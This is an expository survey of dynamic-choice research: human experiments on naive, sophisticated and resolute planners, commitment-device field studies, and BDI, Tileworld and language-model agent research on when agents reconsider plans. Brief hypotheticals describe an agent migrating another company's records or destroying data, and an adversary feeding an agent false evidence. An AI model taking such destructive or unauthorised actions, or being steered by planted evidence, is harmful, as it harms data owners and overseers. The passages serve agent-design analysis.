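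|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 | €13.80 |
| Naive | €28.88 | €19.93 |
| Sophisticated | €24.69 | €17.04 |
| Resolute | €28.88 | €23.32 |

The first division separates the sophisticated type from the naive and resolute types, and the second separates those two from each other.

The resolute type fitted best for 39 students (55 per cent), the sophisticated for 16 (23 per cent), the naive for 9 (13 per cent) and the myopic for 7 (10 per cent). However, the best-fitting type was significantly better than the others at the 5 per cent level for only 36 students, about half of the total. Of these 36, 61 per cent were resolute.

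Before the experiment, Hey and Panaccione tested their method on simulated subjects whose type they knew. In 100 runs for each type, with one set of preferences, the method correctly classified naive and resolute subjects every time and sophisticated subjects 97 times. It misclassified myopic subjects 30 times, 12 of them as resolute. The experiment had so few myopic students that errors at this rate could not have produced a resolute majority.

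Hey and Lotito were surprised to find so many of their students, 40 per cent, resolute. They suggested that allowing 15 minutes for each set of four trees had given students time to work out a strategy and see the value of keeping to it. That explanation does not fit the later experiment well. Hey and Panaccione made students wait only 45 seconds before their first decision and 15 seconds before their second, yet found a larger share of resolute people.

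### What the labels depend on

Both experiments assume a formula for people's preferences and then look for the type that best fits each person's choices. Hey and Lotito tried four combinations of utility and weighting functions, and found that a different combination might have changed the label of only two students. But all four are versions of rank-dependent utility. If people's preferences follow some other theory, someone may be classified as naive or resolute only because the formula is wrong.

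The labels also mean little for people who maximize expected utility, because they make the same choices whether they are naive, sophisticated or resolute. Only 35 of Hey and Panaccione's 71 students departed significantly from expected utility. Of these, 24 were resolute, 7 sophisticated, 2 naive and 2 myopic. Some of the others may have followed a simple rule, such as dividing the money in proportion to the chances. Hey and Panaccione note that this rule gives the same choices as maximizing expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. Someone who uses it will always appear to follow a plan, even if they don't have one.

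In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues treated expected-utility maximizers as a separate category. They repeated the two-stage design but hid the probabilities, so people had to estimate them from a box of coloured squares that kept changing places. Hiding the probabilities required a different formula for preferences, and they acknowledge that the literature offers many. A significant proportion of people were again resolute, sophisticated or expected-utility maximizers. Slightly more people were myopic when the money was hypothetical.

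*Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* sorted people into resolute, naive and sophisticated types in an experiment that gave them partial information along the way. It rejected Bayesian updating for more than half of them. A person who appears to abandon a plan may therefore have kept the same attitude to uncertainty but misjudged the new evidence.

Even correctly classifying a student as resolute doesn't show why they kept to their plan. McClennen's agent and Machina's would divide the €40 in the same way, but only McClennen's would be overriding a preference for a different division. The large share of students classified as resolute is therefore not evidence of willpower.

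### News about an urn

Experiments on ambiguity can test people's choices without assuming a formula, and they found that people followed their plans much less. *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment* (Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort, 2009) used an urn with 10 yellow balls and 20 that were blue or green in unknown proportion. People first chose between betting on yellow and betting on blue, and between betting on "yellow or green" and betting on "blue or green". They then made both choices again for the case where the ball was not green. Each winning bet paid €4.

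Someone who dislikes unknown chances picks yellow in the first choice and "blue or green" in the second. Once green is ruled out, both choices are between yellow and blue. A person who keeps to the plan then picks yellow in the first and blue in the second, while a person who obeys separability picks the same color in both.

Of the 84 people in the analysis, 46 were ambiguity-averse at the start. After the news, 35 of these satisfied separability and dropped the plan, 6 kept to the plan and 5 did neither. Random answers would satisfy separability half the time and keep to the plan a quarter of the time, so the design makes separability the more likely result by chance. But among people who were not neutral about ambiguity, 79 per cent satisfied separability and 12 per cent kept to the plan, so chance does not explain the gap.

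In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021) gave participants real information, whereas the people described above only imagined the news. They filled a bag with 200 numbered cards, of which 66 were red and the rest were blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Each colour had as many odd cards as even ones. Participants chose one colour to bet on if the winning card was odd and one if it was even. They then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose a colour again.

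As in Jaffray's example with the coin, a combined bet can remove the ambiguity. Betting on blue if the card is odd and yellow if it is even wins on exactly 67 of the 200 cards, one more than betting on red in both cases. But once people know that the card is odd, the chance of winning is unknown for blue and known for red. Of the 22 ambiguity-averse people who had chosen a combined bet of this kind, 17 switched to red and 4 kept their earlier choice.

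Across all 157 people, 66 per cent made the same choice before and after the news. That figure is misleading because 43 people had bet on red in both cases, even though the combined bet was slightly better. Bleichrodt and colleagues think these people were mostly taking a shortcut to avoid ambiguity. Not counting them as consistent lowers the share to 39 per cent.

The results are strong evidence that many ambiguity-averse people evaluate a choice afresh when they get news, but they don't show whether those people are naive or sophisticated. Nobody in the card experiment knew that they would choose again, so they had no reason to predict their later choice or make a resolution about it. The two choices also counted separately for payment, so switching to red did not cancel the earlier bet. In Hey and Panaccione's experiment, people knew that they would make a second decision, and their first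 decision determined how much money they would have for it.

### Small stakes and short trees

Most of these experiments require very little resolve. In the €40 problem above, the resolute type puts €23.32 on left in the second stage, though by then they would prefer €19.93. The difference is only about €3.40, and the problem has just a 1 in 27 chance of counting. In the card experiment, betting on red for both odd and even lowered a person's expected winnings by just 5 cents. People who keep to a plan when so little money is at stake may not do so when they face a strong temptation or a large loss. Bleichrodt and colleagues would like to see larger amounts, but warn that if avoiding ambiguity cost more, some people's dislike of it would not show in their choices.

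The trees are also short. A sophisticated person has to predict only one later decision, so we can't explain why so few people were sophisticated by saying that it's hard to reason back through many stages. A resolute person has to remember a plan for only a few minutes. Hey and Panaccione wanted to add more stages, but found it hard to calculate what each type would do even with two stages. They also wanted to test people other than students.

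### Gamblers who chase their losses

The psychologists Rachel Barkan and Jerome Busemeyer asked people to plan whether they would accept a second gamble if they won the first, and whether they would if they lost it. People then played the first gamble and decided again about the second. Those who changed their minds after a win tended to turn down a gamble they had planned to take, while those who changed their minds after a loss tended to take one they had planned to refuse.

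Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, found the same pattern outside the laboratory when they compared traders' plans with their later decisions in brokerage data. They also ran experiments. A 2020 draft by Heimer and colleagues reports 190,000 observations for the brokerage data and 940 for two of the experiments. People accepted risk with a "loss-exit" strategy, planning to continue after gains and stop after losses, but then tended to do the reverse, taking gains early and chasing losses. Hu and Zhou's casino gambler, described earlier, changes course in the same way.

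For example, suppose someone can bet £100 on a fair coin up to twice, and plans to bet again only after a win. This plan gives them a 1/4 chance of gaining £200, a 1/4 chance of breaking even and a 1/2 chance of losing £100. If they instead stop after a win and bet again after a loss, they have a 1/2 chance of gaining £100, a 1/4 chance of breaking even and a 1/4 chance of losing £200. The average result is still zero, but the largest possible loss has doubled.

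Heimer and colleagues also found that more people accepted the risk when they could commit to their initial strategy. A naive person would not need this offer, because they expect to follow the strategy anyway. So some of the people who accepted only with a commitment probably foresaw that they would not follow their plan without it. People who accepted without a commitment and then chased their losses look naive. But a sophisticated person might also take a gamble they expected to handle badly, if it still seemed better than not playing.

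## Field experiments on voluntary precommitment

In Heimer and colleagues' experiments, some people took a gamble only when they could commit to a strategy. Economists have also offered people ways to bind themselves in ordinary life, in experiments on savings, wages and smoking. These offers test sophistication, since only people who expect to abandon a plan have a reason to pay to bind themselves to it.

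Laibson (2018) uses a simple model to make this prediction. A person decides how much effort, e, to put into a task. The effort reduces their well-being by e²/2 on the day and raises it by e later. Well in advance, both effects are in the future, so the person weighs them equally and wants to maximize e − e²/2. The best choice is e = 1, which is worth 0.5. On the day, the loss is immediate but the gain is still in the future. If the person has present bias and counts later gains at half their value, they now maximize 0.5e − e²/2 and choose e = 0.5, which is worth only 0.375 by their earlier judgement.

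A sophisticated person would therefore give up as much as 0.125 to bind themselves to e = 1. A naive person expects to choose 1 anyway, so they would pay nothing and prefer to stay free. Many people may be in between. Someone who expects to count later rewards at 0.8, but will actually count them at 0.5, thinks binding is worth only 0.02. If the fee is due today, they will pay even less, because they count the fee in full but discount the later benefit.

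The test works best with a pure commitment, which offers nothing except the restriction. If a locked savings account also paid extra interest, people without self-control problems would want it too.

### Deadlines that people set for themselves

Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, studied 99 professionals who each had to write three short papers for a course. One class had evenly spaced deadlines. In the other, people set their own deadlines at the start and lost 1 per cent of a paper's grade for each day they were late. They gained nothing by setting early deadlines, since they could set every deadline for the last day and still plan to finish sooner. Only 27 per cent chose the last day for all three papers. On average, people set the deadline for their first paper 42 days before the end of the course.

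The class with evenly spaced deadlines had an average grade of 88.8, compared with 85.7 for the other class. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people know they procrastinate but don't set the best deadlines for themselves. However, they assigned whole classes to the two conditions, so some other difference between the classes might explain the gap.

Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) had 60 students proofread three dull texts and randomly assigned them to different deadline conditions. Students earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who set their own found fewer, and those with a single deadline at the end found the fewest.

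*Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2024), which *Psychological Science* published in July 2026, repeated the proofreading study with 120 people and twice the pay but did not reproduce its result. The deadlines had no detectable effect on errors found, days late or earnings. Only 54 people submitted all three texts, whereas everyone did in the original study.

The replication also found odd patterns in the original data. People who find many errors in one text should tend to find many in the next. In the new data the correlation between texts was at least 0.82, but in the original data it was weak and sometimes negative. When people in the replication estimated how long they had worked, about 90 per cent of their answers ended in 0 or 5. In the original data only 21 per cent did, close to the 20 per cent expected from random digits. The replication took place online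 and more than 20 years later, which might explain some of the difference in results, but the patterns it found are good reason not to rely on the original finding.

The demand for deadlines did reappear: 37 of the 40 people who could set their own deadlines did so for the first two texts. People may therefore correctly expect to procrastinate but overestimate how much a deadline will help. Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman had already found that strict deadlines made performance worse on tasks that people had to finish to get any credit. People put off the work until shortly before the deadline, and then it took longer than they expected.

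### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a Philippine bank that offered 710 clients a locked savings account. Clients chose a date or an amount, and could not withdraw their money until they reached it. 202 clients (28 per cent) opened the account, even though it paid the same interest as an ordinary one.

After a year, clients assigned to receive the offer, including those who declined it, had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos more than a control group. This was only about $8, but it equalled 81 per cent of their earlier savings. The estimate was imprecise, and significant only at the 10 per cent level. Another group received a visit encouraging them to save, without the offer of a locked account. The offer did not raise average savings significantly more than the visit did, but the share of clients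 whose savings grew was 5.6 percentage points higher with the offer than with the visit. That share is less sensitive than the average to a few very large balances.

Ashraf and colleagues also tested whether present bias predicted who would accept a locked account. They had asked clients to choose between a sum of money now and a larger sum in a month, and then between the same sums in six and seven months. Women who were impatient only in the first choice were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open a locked account. For men, the difference was small and not significant. The result for women fits the theory, but it was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Some clients may have wanted to protect their money from relatives rather than from their future selves.

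In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a harsher contract on smokers in the Philippines. Those who signed paid money into an account for six months, then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Eleven per cent of smokers offered the contract signed it, and they deposited an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income.

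The researchers gave everyone a surprise test after 12 months, when no deposits were at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how one counts people who were not tested. Few smokers signed the contract, so if it helped only those who did, even the lower estimate implies that it raised their chance of passing by about 31 percentage points. The higher estimate implies an increase of 52 points, which looks too large because only 34 per cent of those who signed had passed at six months.

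The other 66 per cent failed and lost their deposits. They may have been overconfident, but a sophisticated smoker might also sign a contract they will probably fail, if it raises their chance of quitting by enough.

### Workers who chose to risk half their pay

The best evidence that some people foresee their lapses comes from *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015), an eight-month study of 102 workers at an Indian data-entry firm. The firm normally paid 0.03 rupees for each field of data a worker entered accurately. On randomly chosen days, workers could set a target and receive only half that rate if they missed it. A worker who set a target of 4,000 fields and entered 3,900 would earn 58.5 rupees from the piece rate instead of 117. Reaching the target brought no bonus, so setting one could only lower a worker's pay for a given amount of work.

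Workers who were present chose a target 36 per cent of the time. Choosing one raised their output by about 6 per cent, as much as an 18 per cent increase in the piece rate would have. They missed their targets only 2.6 per cent of the time.

The researchers also measured present bias separately, by how much a worker's output rose on payday. Workers were paid weekly and produced 8 per cent more on payday than at the start of the pay week. Those whose output rose most on payday were 14 percentage points more likely to set targets. They also gained the most from being able to set targets, while other workers had no detectable gain. The link between payday effects and targets grew stronger with experience, as one would expect if workers were learning about their own habits.

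Workers were about equally likely to choose a target the evening before work or in the morning, although present bias should make a target more attractive the evening before, when the effort is further away. Kaur and colleagues suggest that this was because workers had a better idea by morning of what target they could reach, since they knew how long their commute had taken and whether the network was slow. When there was little uncertainty of this kind, workers were more likely to set targets the evening before.

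### Choosing a commitment and failing it

People can accept a commitment without understanding their own weakness. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, studied 913 people in the Philippines who had made savings plans for a coming expense, such as school fees. A bank offered half of them an account that required regular deposits. Clients chose a penalty that would go to charity if they missed the plan. Of those offered the account, 27 per cent accepted, but 55 per cent of those who accepted defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

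John thinks that many clients chose penalties that were too small. Suppose a deposit costs someone 100 when it is due and brings a benefit worth 160 later. If they count later benefits at half their value, the benefit will feel worth only 80, so they will skip the deposit unless the penalty is more than 20. But if they expect to count later benefits at 0.6 of their value, they expect the benefit to feel worth 96 and think a penalty of 5 will be enough. They choose 5, skip the deposit anyway, and pay the penalty, so they would have been better off without the account. A fully sophisticated person would choose a penalty above 20 or refuse the account. Someone who expected to count later benefits at 0.7 would see no need for it.

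The data fit this explanation. John measured sophistication by combining people's time inconsistency with how much temptation they said they felt. More sophisticated people were less likely to accept the account, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less. Most clients either stopped right after opening the account or completed the plan. If bad luck had caused the defaults, more people would probably have stopped partway.

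The account still raised average bank savings by 429 pesos compared with the control group, so average savings can rise even when more than half of the people who sign up incur losses. Another quarter of the people were offered a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues tested, which raised savings by only 148 pesos.

| Commitment | Accepted | Followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Locked savings (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | 10% of those with a target amount reached it in a year |
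| Smoking deposit (Giné and colleagues) | 11% | 34% passed the six-month test |
| Daily work target (Kaur and colleagues) | 36% of offers | 97% of targets met |
| Regular deposits (John) | 27% | 45% completed the plan |
| Locked savings (John) | 42% | 21% deposited again after opening |

The data-entry workers did far better than the others. They set cautious targets, risked half a day's piece-rate pay, and could try again after a bad choice. The savers and smokers mostly had one chance to choose a contract that lasted months.

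Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, raise a more basic doubt about why people accept commitment contracts. They offered gym members some contracts that penalized them for going too rarely and others that penalized them for going too often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Present bias can't explain both choices, since a person who expects to exercise too little has no reason to discourage exercise. Some people must have misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, or accepted for some other reason, such as pleasing the researchers. Brodeur's 2024 reanalysis of the data confirmed the main results.

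Noise of this kind could explain much of the demand for a single free offer. It is a weaker explanation for the data-entry workers, who chose repeatedly with real wages at stake and whose choices matched their payday habits. Charging for a commitment can discourage careless acceptance. In Frank Schilbach's study of alcohol use, which John reviews, 49 per cent of people chose payments that depended on passing an alcohol test when this choice was free, and 32 per cent did when it was costly.

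### Commitment against flexibility

Outside experiments, few people buy pure commitments. In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, Laibson (2015) gives examples such as software that blocks distracting websites and a promise to pay three colleagues $1,000 each if a draft is late, and asks why such arrangements are rare if present bias is common. The reasons include partial naivety, the direct cost of commitment, and changes in the value of a person's time, which mean they may not want to do tomorrow what seems best today. In a model with realistic numbers, Laibson finds that the costs of commitment often outweigh its perceived benefits, and concludes that demand for commitment arises only in special cases.

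One can see how this works by adding uncertainty to the effort model. Let the reward for each unit of effort be r, which averages 1 but becomes known only on the day. The best effort is now r. A person bound to an effort of 1 still gets 0.5 on average. A free person who counts later rewards at a fraction b chooses an effort of br, which is too low but at least responds to the news. If r has standard deviation s, the free person's average payoff, judged in advance, is

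(b − b²/2)(1 + s²).

The table gives this payoff for three levels of bias. In the last two columns, the two values of r are equally likely.

| Weight on later rewards (b) | r always 1 | r is 0.7 or 1.3 | r is 0.4 or 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.409 | 0.510 |
| 0.8 | 0.480 | 0.523 | 0.653 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.680 |

Binding is worth 0.5 in every case. The person with b = 0.5 should bind themselves unless r varies as much as in the last column. The person with b = 0.8 should do so only if r has a standard deviation below about 0.2. Someone with no present bias never gains from binding, and loses whenever r varies. A sophisticated person may therefore have good reasons to refuse a commitment, so an observer who treats refusal as a sign of naivety will misclassify them.

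A commitment can allow some flexibility. John cites theoretical work by Manuel Amador and colleagues, who found that the best contract for people who value both commitment and flexibility requires a minimum amount of saving in each period. This prevents the worst lapses but lets people save more when they can. The locked account that Ashraf and colleagues tested instead let clients withdraw their money early if they produced a hospital bill, a relative's death certificate or proof that they had moved away. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. J-PAL (2021), a network of poverty researchers, reviewed twelve randomized evaluations of commitment savings and concluded that no single product suits everyone.

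### From savers to software

Most artificial agents are closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. A program that gives a downside the same weight whether it comes today or tomorrow has no present bias to guard against. When the database agent finds another company's records in the backup, it has new information but the same goals. If it had bound itself to migrate after every passed test, it could not act on that information.

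Binding an agent can still help when its designer expects its later judgement to be worse than its earlier one, which might be because it plans over too short a horizon or because an attacker is likely to feed it false evidence. The designer then faces the same trade-off as the savers, except that the commitment guards against predictable error instead of temptation. A fixed commitment does more harm the more often the agent's new information is sound.

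The experiments suggest some ways to reduce that drawback. An agent can settle ordinary uncertainties before it commits, like the data-entry workers who knew more by the morning. The database agent, for example, could read a sample of the records before it commits to a schedule. It also matters whether a commitment forbids an act or requires one. If circumstances change, a rule against erasing the old copy until somebody has checked the new one causes little more than delay and extra storage use, while a rule that requires the agent to migrate could destroy data. Where the agent needs a way out of a commitment, the designer can ask for evidence that someone else can check, as the bank did with hospital bills.

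The figures for take-up and default do not transfer to AI agents, because they describe particular people facing particular temptations. An agent's willingness to accept a restriction is also poor evidence that it can predict its own behaviour. A designer has options that the bank lacked. John's clients had to guess how large a penalty would stop them from defaulting, whereas a designer can run an agent through the same simulated task many times to see when it abandons its plan. The designer can also withhold permission to erase data, which works however strongly the agent comes to favour erasing it.

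## When software agents should reconsider: commitment strategies and simulations

Theories of dynamic choice mostly assume that the world stays the same while an agent deliberates. But the facts may change before a robot finishes planning. In the late 1980s, AI researchers working on this problem turned to Bratman's view that a plan is useful partly because it settles a question and lets the agent stop thinking about it.

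### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The design that came out of this work is the belief-desire-intention agent, or BDI agent. Its beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are the outcomes it would like, and its intentions are the ones it has committed itself to pursuing. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, describe the loop that such an agent runs:

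1. Observe the world and update the beliefs.
2. Decide whether to reconsider the intentions.
3. If so, list the options, choose what to intend, and make a new plan if the old one no longer fits.
4. Carry out the next step of the plan, then return to the start.

An agent that always reconsiders at the second step is naive, while one that doesn't reconsider until it finishes its plan behaves like a resolute agent.

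Either habit can make an agent useless. Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) show this in *Intention as Commitment toward Time* with a household robot called Bobby. The first version of Bobby drops its current task whenever it gets a new order. Sent out for beer, it turns back to clean the house, and then someone asks it to clear snow off a car. A later version keeps a timetable that it can't rearrange. It intends to shop for dinner at 2 p.m., accepts a three-hour cleaning job at noon, and never gets to the shop.

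Van Zee and colleagues propose that intentions should rest on assumptions. An agent may intend an act without knowing whether the conditions for it will hold, but not if it believes they won't. If an agent, Bobby, plans to cook for guests and learns that they aren't coming, it drops the cooking and the shopping, along with any beliefs that depended on them. The rule only keeps intentions consistent, which isn't always enough. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food and then cleaning equipment, but can't afford both. If robbing a bank in between is the only way to do both, Bobby's intentions may commit it to the robbery.

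### Three strengths of commitment

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defined three rules for how long an agent keeps an intention. The last column of the table below shows how each rule applies to the database agent when it finds another company's records in the backup.

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | Database agent |
|---|---|---|
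| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | Migrates |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes it can | Migrates, because it still can |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Stops, if its goal was to move the right records |

Open-minded commitment therefore depends on how the agent describes its goal. If the goal is just "migrate the database", the discovery doesn't affect it. An open-minded agent also gives up when it thinks success is impossible, because Rao and Georgeff allow an agent to have only goals it believes it can achieve. They mention a mixed type that may change its ends but doesn't reconsider a means once it has chosen it.

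Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent can drop an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so it will eventually believe this. It will actually have succeeded only if its beliefs are true.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff measured how much commitment helps. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear at random and later vanish. The agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes and can see the whole grid instantly. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, and how long the agent took to make a plan. A bold agent finished each plan before making another, while a cautious agent replanned at every step. They measured each agent's effectiveness as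 the share of possible points it won.

Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes four. A bold agent that plans once arrives after 14 units, while a cautious agent that plans before every step arrives after 50. If the hole lasts for 30 units, only the bold agent reaches it in time. If planning takes no time, both can arrive after ten units, and the cautious agent can also turn aside for a closer hole.

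Bold agents did better in slow worlds, where their plans rarely went out of date. Cautious agents did better in fast worlds if planning took little time. Kinny and Georgeff then let the bold agent stop early, but only if its target hole had disappeared. With this change, it beat the more cautious agents throughout. It was now single-minded in Rao and Georgeff's sense, because it gave up a target only when the target could no longer be reached.

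Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel, build stockpiles and match the shapes of tiles to holes. The experiment tested 14 strengths of commitment at each of 11 rates of change in the world, with 51 runs per combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate, though the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds.

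The advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up, because the agent had more new options to consider and less time to consider them. At very high speeds the advantage shrank, because the agent completed few tasks, so ignoring a good opportunity did more harm. Committed agents passed over options that conflicted with their plan unless one looked important enough to trigger an override defined in advance.

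#### Choosing when to deliberate

Kinny and Georgeff fixed each agent's habit before the simulation began. Schut and Wooldridge let the agent decide as it went along. Following earlier work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, they treated deliberation as one more action, which is worth taking if the expected improvement in the plan is worth more than the time it takes. In Tileworld, they turned this into a simple rule. The agent keeps going if

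distance to its target < average distance to a square / estimated number of new holes.

Suppose the average distance is 10 and about two holes have probably appeared since the agent last deliberated. The agent will continue towards a hole four squares away but reconsider if the hole is eight squares away, because one of the new holes may well be closer.

Schut and Wooldridge tested this adaptive agent in trials of 15,000 steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one until the world was changing about 28 times as fast as the agent could act, and the cautious agent won at higher speeds. The adaptive agent beat both at every speed. When planning was slow, it scored about as well as the bold agent but took far fewer actions. It also reconsidered more often when planning was slow, because more of the world can change while the agent is making a slow plan, so the plan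 goes out of date sooner.

This agent adapted its behaviour, but Schut and Wooldridge told it how fast its world was changing. They left having the agent learn that rate to future work.

### Promises when the rewards are uncertain

In Tileworld, an agent can drop a plan without letting anyone down. Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, consider an agent that has promised someone a result it can't guarantee, and that learns along the way how much reward it would give up by keeping the promise. On their definition, the agent honours the promise, whether or not the result occurs, if it follows a policy that would produce the result with at least the stated probability, judged from when it made the promise.

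In the main example, a robot can open a gate for a user by pressing a switch, which works 70 per cent of the time. An open gate saves the user a long detour. At each step there is a 10 per cent chance that a crowd will gather, which would make being at the switch much worse for the robot. The robot promises to open the gate by a certain time with at least a certain probability.

If there is time for two tries, the chance of success is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, so the robot can promise 0.9. If the first try fails, the chance falls to 0.7, and the robot can do nothing to raise it back to 0.9. But it has not broken its promise, and it keeps the promise by trying again.

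Durfee and Singh compare three ways to choose and revise the robot's policy.

- **Expanded Belief-State** works out in advance how to respond to everything the robot might learn about its rewards. This gives the best results, but the number of branches soon becomes unmanageable.
- **Mean Reward** chooses the policy that is best for the average reward and follows it whatever the robot learns.
- **Commitment-Constrained Iterative Mean Reward** chooses again after each step, using the robot's latest beliefs about its rewards. It considers only policies that include the actions already taken and would have met the promise from the start.

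The third method always has at least one policy to choose from, because the policy the agent was already following qualifies. Durfee and Singh proved that the method's expected value is at least that of Mean Reward and at most that of Expanded Belief-State. It can also run orders of magnitude faster than Expanded Belief-State. When the robot had time for two tries, the third method did best when the robot promised a probability of 0.75, while the other two did best at about 0.9. The weaker promise left the robot with more ways to respond to a crowd.

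#### Walking away from the gate

A second version of the problem has one switch, which always works. A crowd forms half the time, and after its first step the robot learns whether one has formed. An open gate is worth 3 to the user.

| Policy | Robot, no crowd | Robot, crowd | User, on average | Total, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always open the gate | 1.01 | −5.01 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Open it only if there is no crowd | 1.01 | −0.81 | 1.5 | 1.60 |
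| Never open it | −0.79 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.80 |

(Durfee and Singh give the robot's average for always opening the gate as −3, but their figures for the two cases average −2. The order of the policies is the same either way.)

Expanded Belief-State finds the middle policy, so the robot promises to open the gate with probability 0.5. The third method doesn't plan for what the robot might learn, so the robot promises to open the gate with certainty and then has to do so even in a crowd. Durfee and Singh were developing an extension that adds the missing branch once the robot has made its observation, but by then the robot may have taken a step it can't undo.

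Another way to let the robot leave is to charge it an exit penalty. Durfee and Singh discuss contracts like this, which Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser designed. In a crowd, the robot gains 4.20 by walking away, so it will leave if the penalty is lower. A penalty of 3, paid to the user, would exactly cover her loss and lead the robot to the best policy in the table.

Durfee and Singh object that the user can't tell from the penalty how likely the robot is to leave, because she doesn't know its other goals or its chances of success. A promise with a stated probability of 0.5 helps her decide whether to wait at the gate. But a penalty is easier to enforce, because an outsider can check whether the robot paid it, while finding the gate closed once doesn't show that the robot broke a promise it expected to fulfil only half the time.

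### How the strategies relate to the three approaches

A cautious agent is naive, but its goals are stable, so replanning at worst wastes time. A bold agent carries out its plan like a resolute agent, but it never looks for an option it might now prefer, so it is more like Holton's smoker than McClennen's resolute chooser. The adaptive agent is sophisticated in a limited way, because it predicts whether further thought is likely to change its plan.

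The gate problem separates sophisticated from resolute choice more clearly. Suppose the robot cares only about its own rewards once it has made its promise. A sophisticated robot foresees that it will leave if a crowd forms, so it promises only 0.5. That is the best policy when the open gate is worth 3 to the user. If the gate is worth 5, always opening it is better, with an average total of 3.0 compared with 2.6. Without a penalty or some other way to bind itself, only a resolute robot can honestly promise to always open the gate, because in a crowd it would have to give up the 4.20 it could gain by leaving.

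All of these agents worked under easy conditions. In Kinny and Georgeff's simulations, the agent could see when its target vanished without any extra work. A software agent may have to open a file or run a test to discover such a change, so it must also decide when to look.

The researchers also told the agents how their worlds worked, and Durfee and Singh's definition depends on agents knowing this. News about rewards doesn't change the chance that a policy will open the gate, so the robot can always keep its promise by ignoring the news. But if it learns that the switch works only 20 per cent of the time, its old policy no longer offers the promised chance of success, and perhaps no policy does. The robot may then be unable to meet a requirement to achieve that chance, but letting it switch to any policy would make its promise mean little. Durfee and Singh leave this as an open problem.

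The agents also had no opponents. An adversary in Tileworld could keep distracting a cautious agent by making a closer hole appear whenever the agent neared its target. It could also stop the improved bold agent by making that agent's target seem to vanish.

### Reconsideration triggers for language-model agents

These simulations are decades old, but language-model agents have made the question relevant again, because each new plan uses tokens as well as time. Many of these agents reason before every tool call, which makes them cautious in Kinny and Georgeff's sense. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with writing a complete plan and replanning only when a tool call fails. They tested four models on questions that required several searches of a database or Wikipedia.

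Planning in full, the bolder method, was about as accurate overall as planning step by step and typically used a half to a third as many tokens. On one set of database questions, for example, GPT-5-mini was right 90.1 per cent of the time with full plans and 91.2 per cent with step-by-step planning, which used 4.6 times as many input tokens. However, Qwen3 did about 10 percentage points better step by step on the Wikipedia questions, and Gemini 3 Flash did about 15 points worse step by step on one set of database questions.

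Otani and colleagues' method replans when a tool call fails, much as the bold agent replans when its target hole disappears. Like any agent with a single trigger for replanning, it can miss other problems, such as a tool that returns a wrong answer without reporting a failure. The researchers limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks with stable data, and think step-by-step planning may still be better when an agent has to explore.

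*PilotRL* (2025) found the opposite in BabyAI, a simulated world in which agents follow instructions. Updating the plan every five steps instead of every step lowered the success rate by 14.96 per cent. However, *PilotRL*'s method updates the plan at every step, so its trained agent may have been poorly prepared for less frequent updates.

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) take up the problem that Schut and Wooldridge left open. They first found that planning at intermediate intervals beat both planning at every step and never planning. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model to decide when to replan, with a penalty for the tokens it used. In principle, it should replan when the expected improvement outweighs the combined drawbacks of token use, delay and instability (switching back and forth between plans). But their test worlds pause while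 the agent thinks, so delay does no harm, whereas in Tileworld it was the main reason for commitment.

A designer can also specify when the agent should reconsider. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes software around the model that carries out an adopted plan through a series of checks until something triggers reconsideration, such as new evidence, a condition for the plan that no longer holds, or a risk above a set limit.

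Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, reviewed eight general agent frameworks and 42 more specialized systems. Some used explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, but Fan and Lan found no reusable design that covered the whole life of a commitment, from adopting it to suspending or abandoning it. They propose a lasting record of each intention that includes its goal, the reason for it, the plan, the conditions for continuing and the triggers for reconsidering. The record also says who has authority over the intention, and the power to change the method is separate from the power to change the goal. For the database agent, part of such a record might look like this:

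| Trigger | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| A tool call fails | Try another method for the same step |
| Copying takes twice as long as expected | Make a new plan for the same goal |
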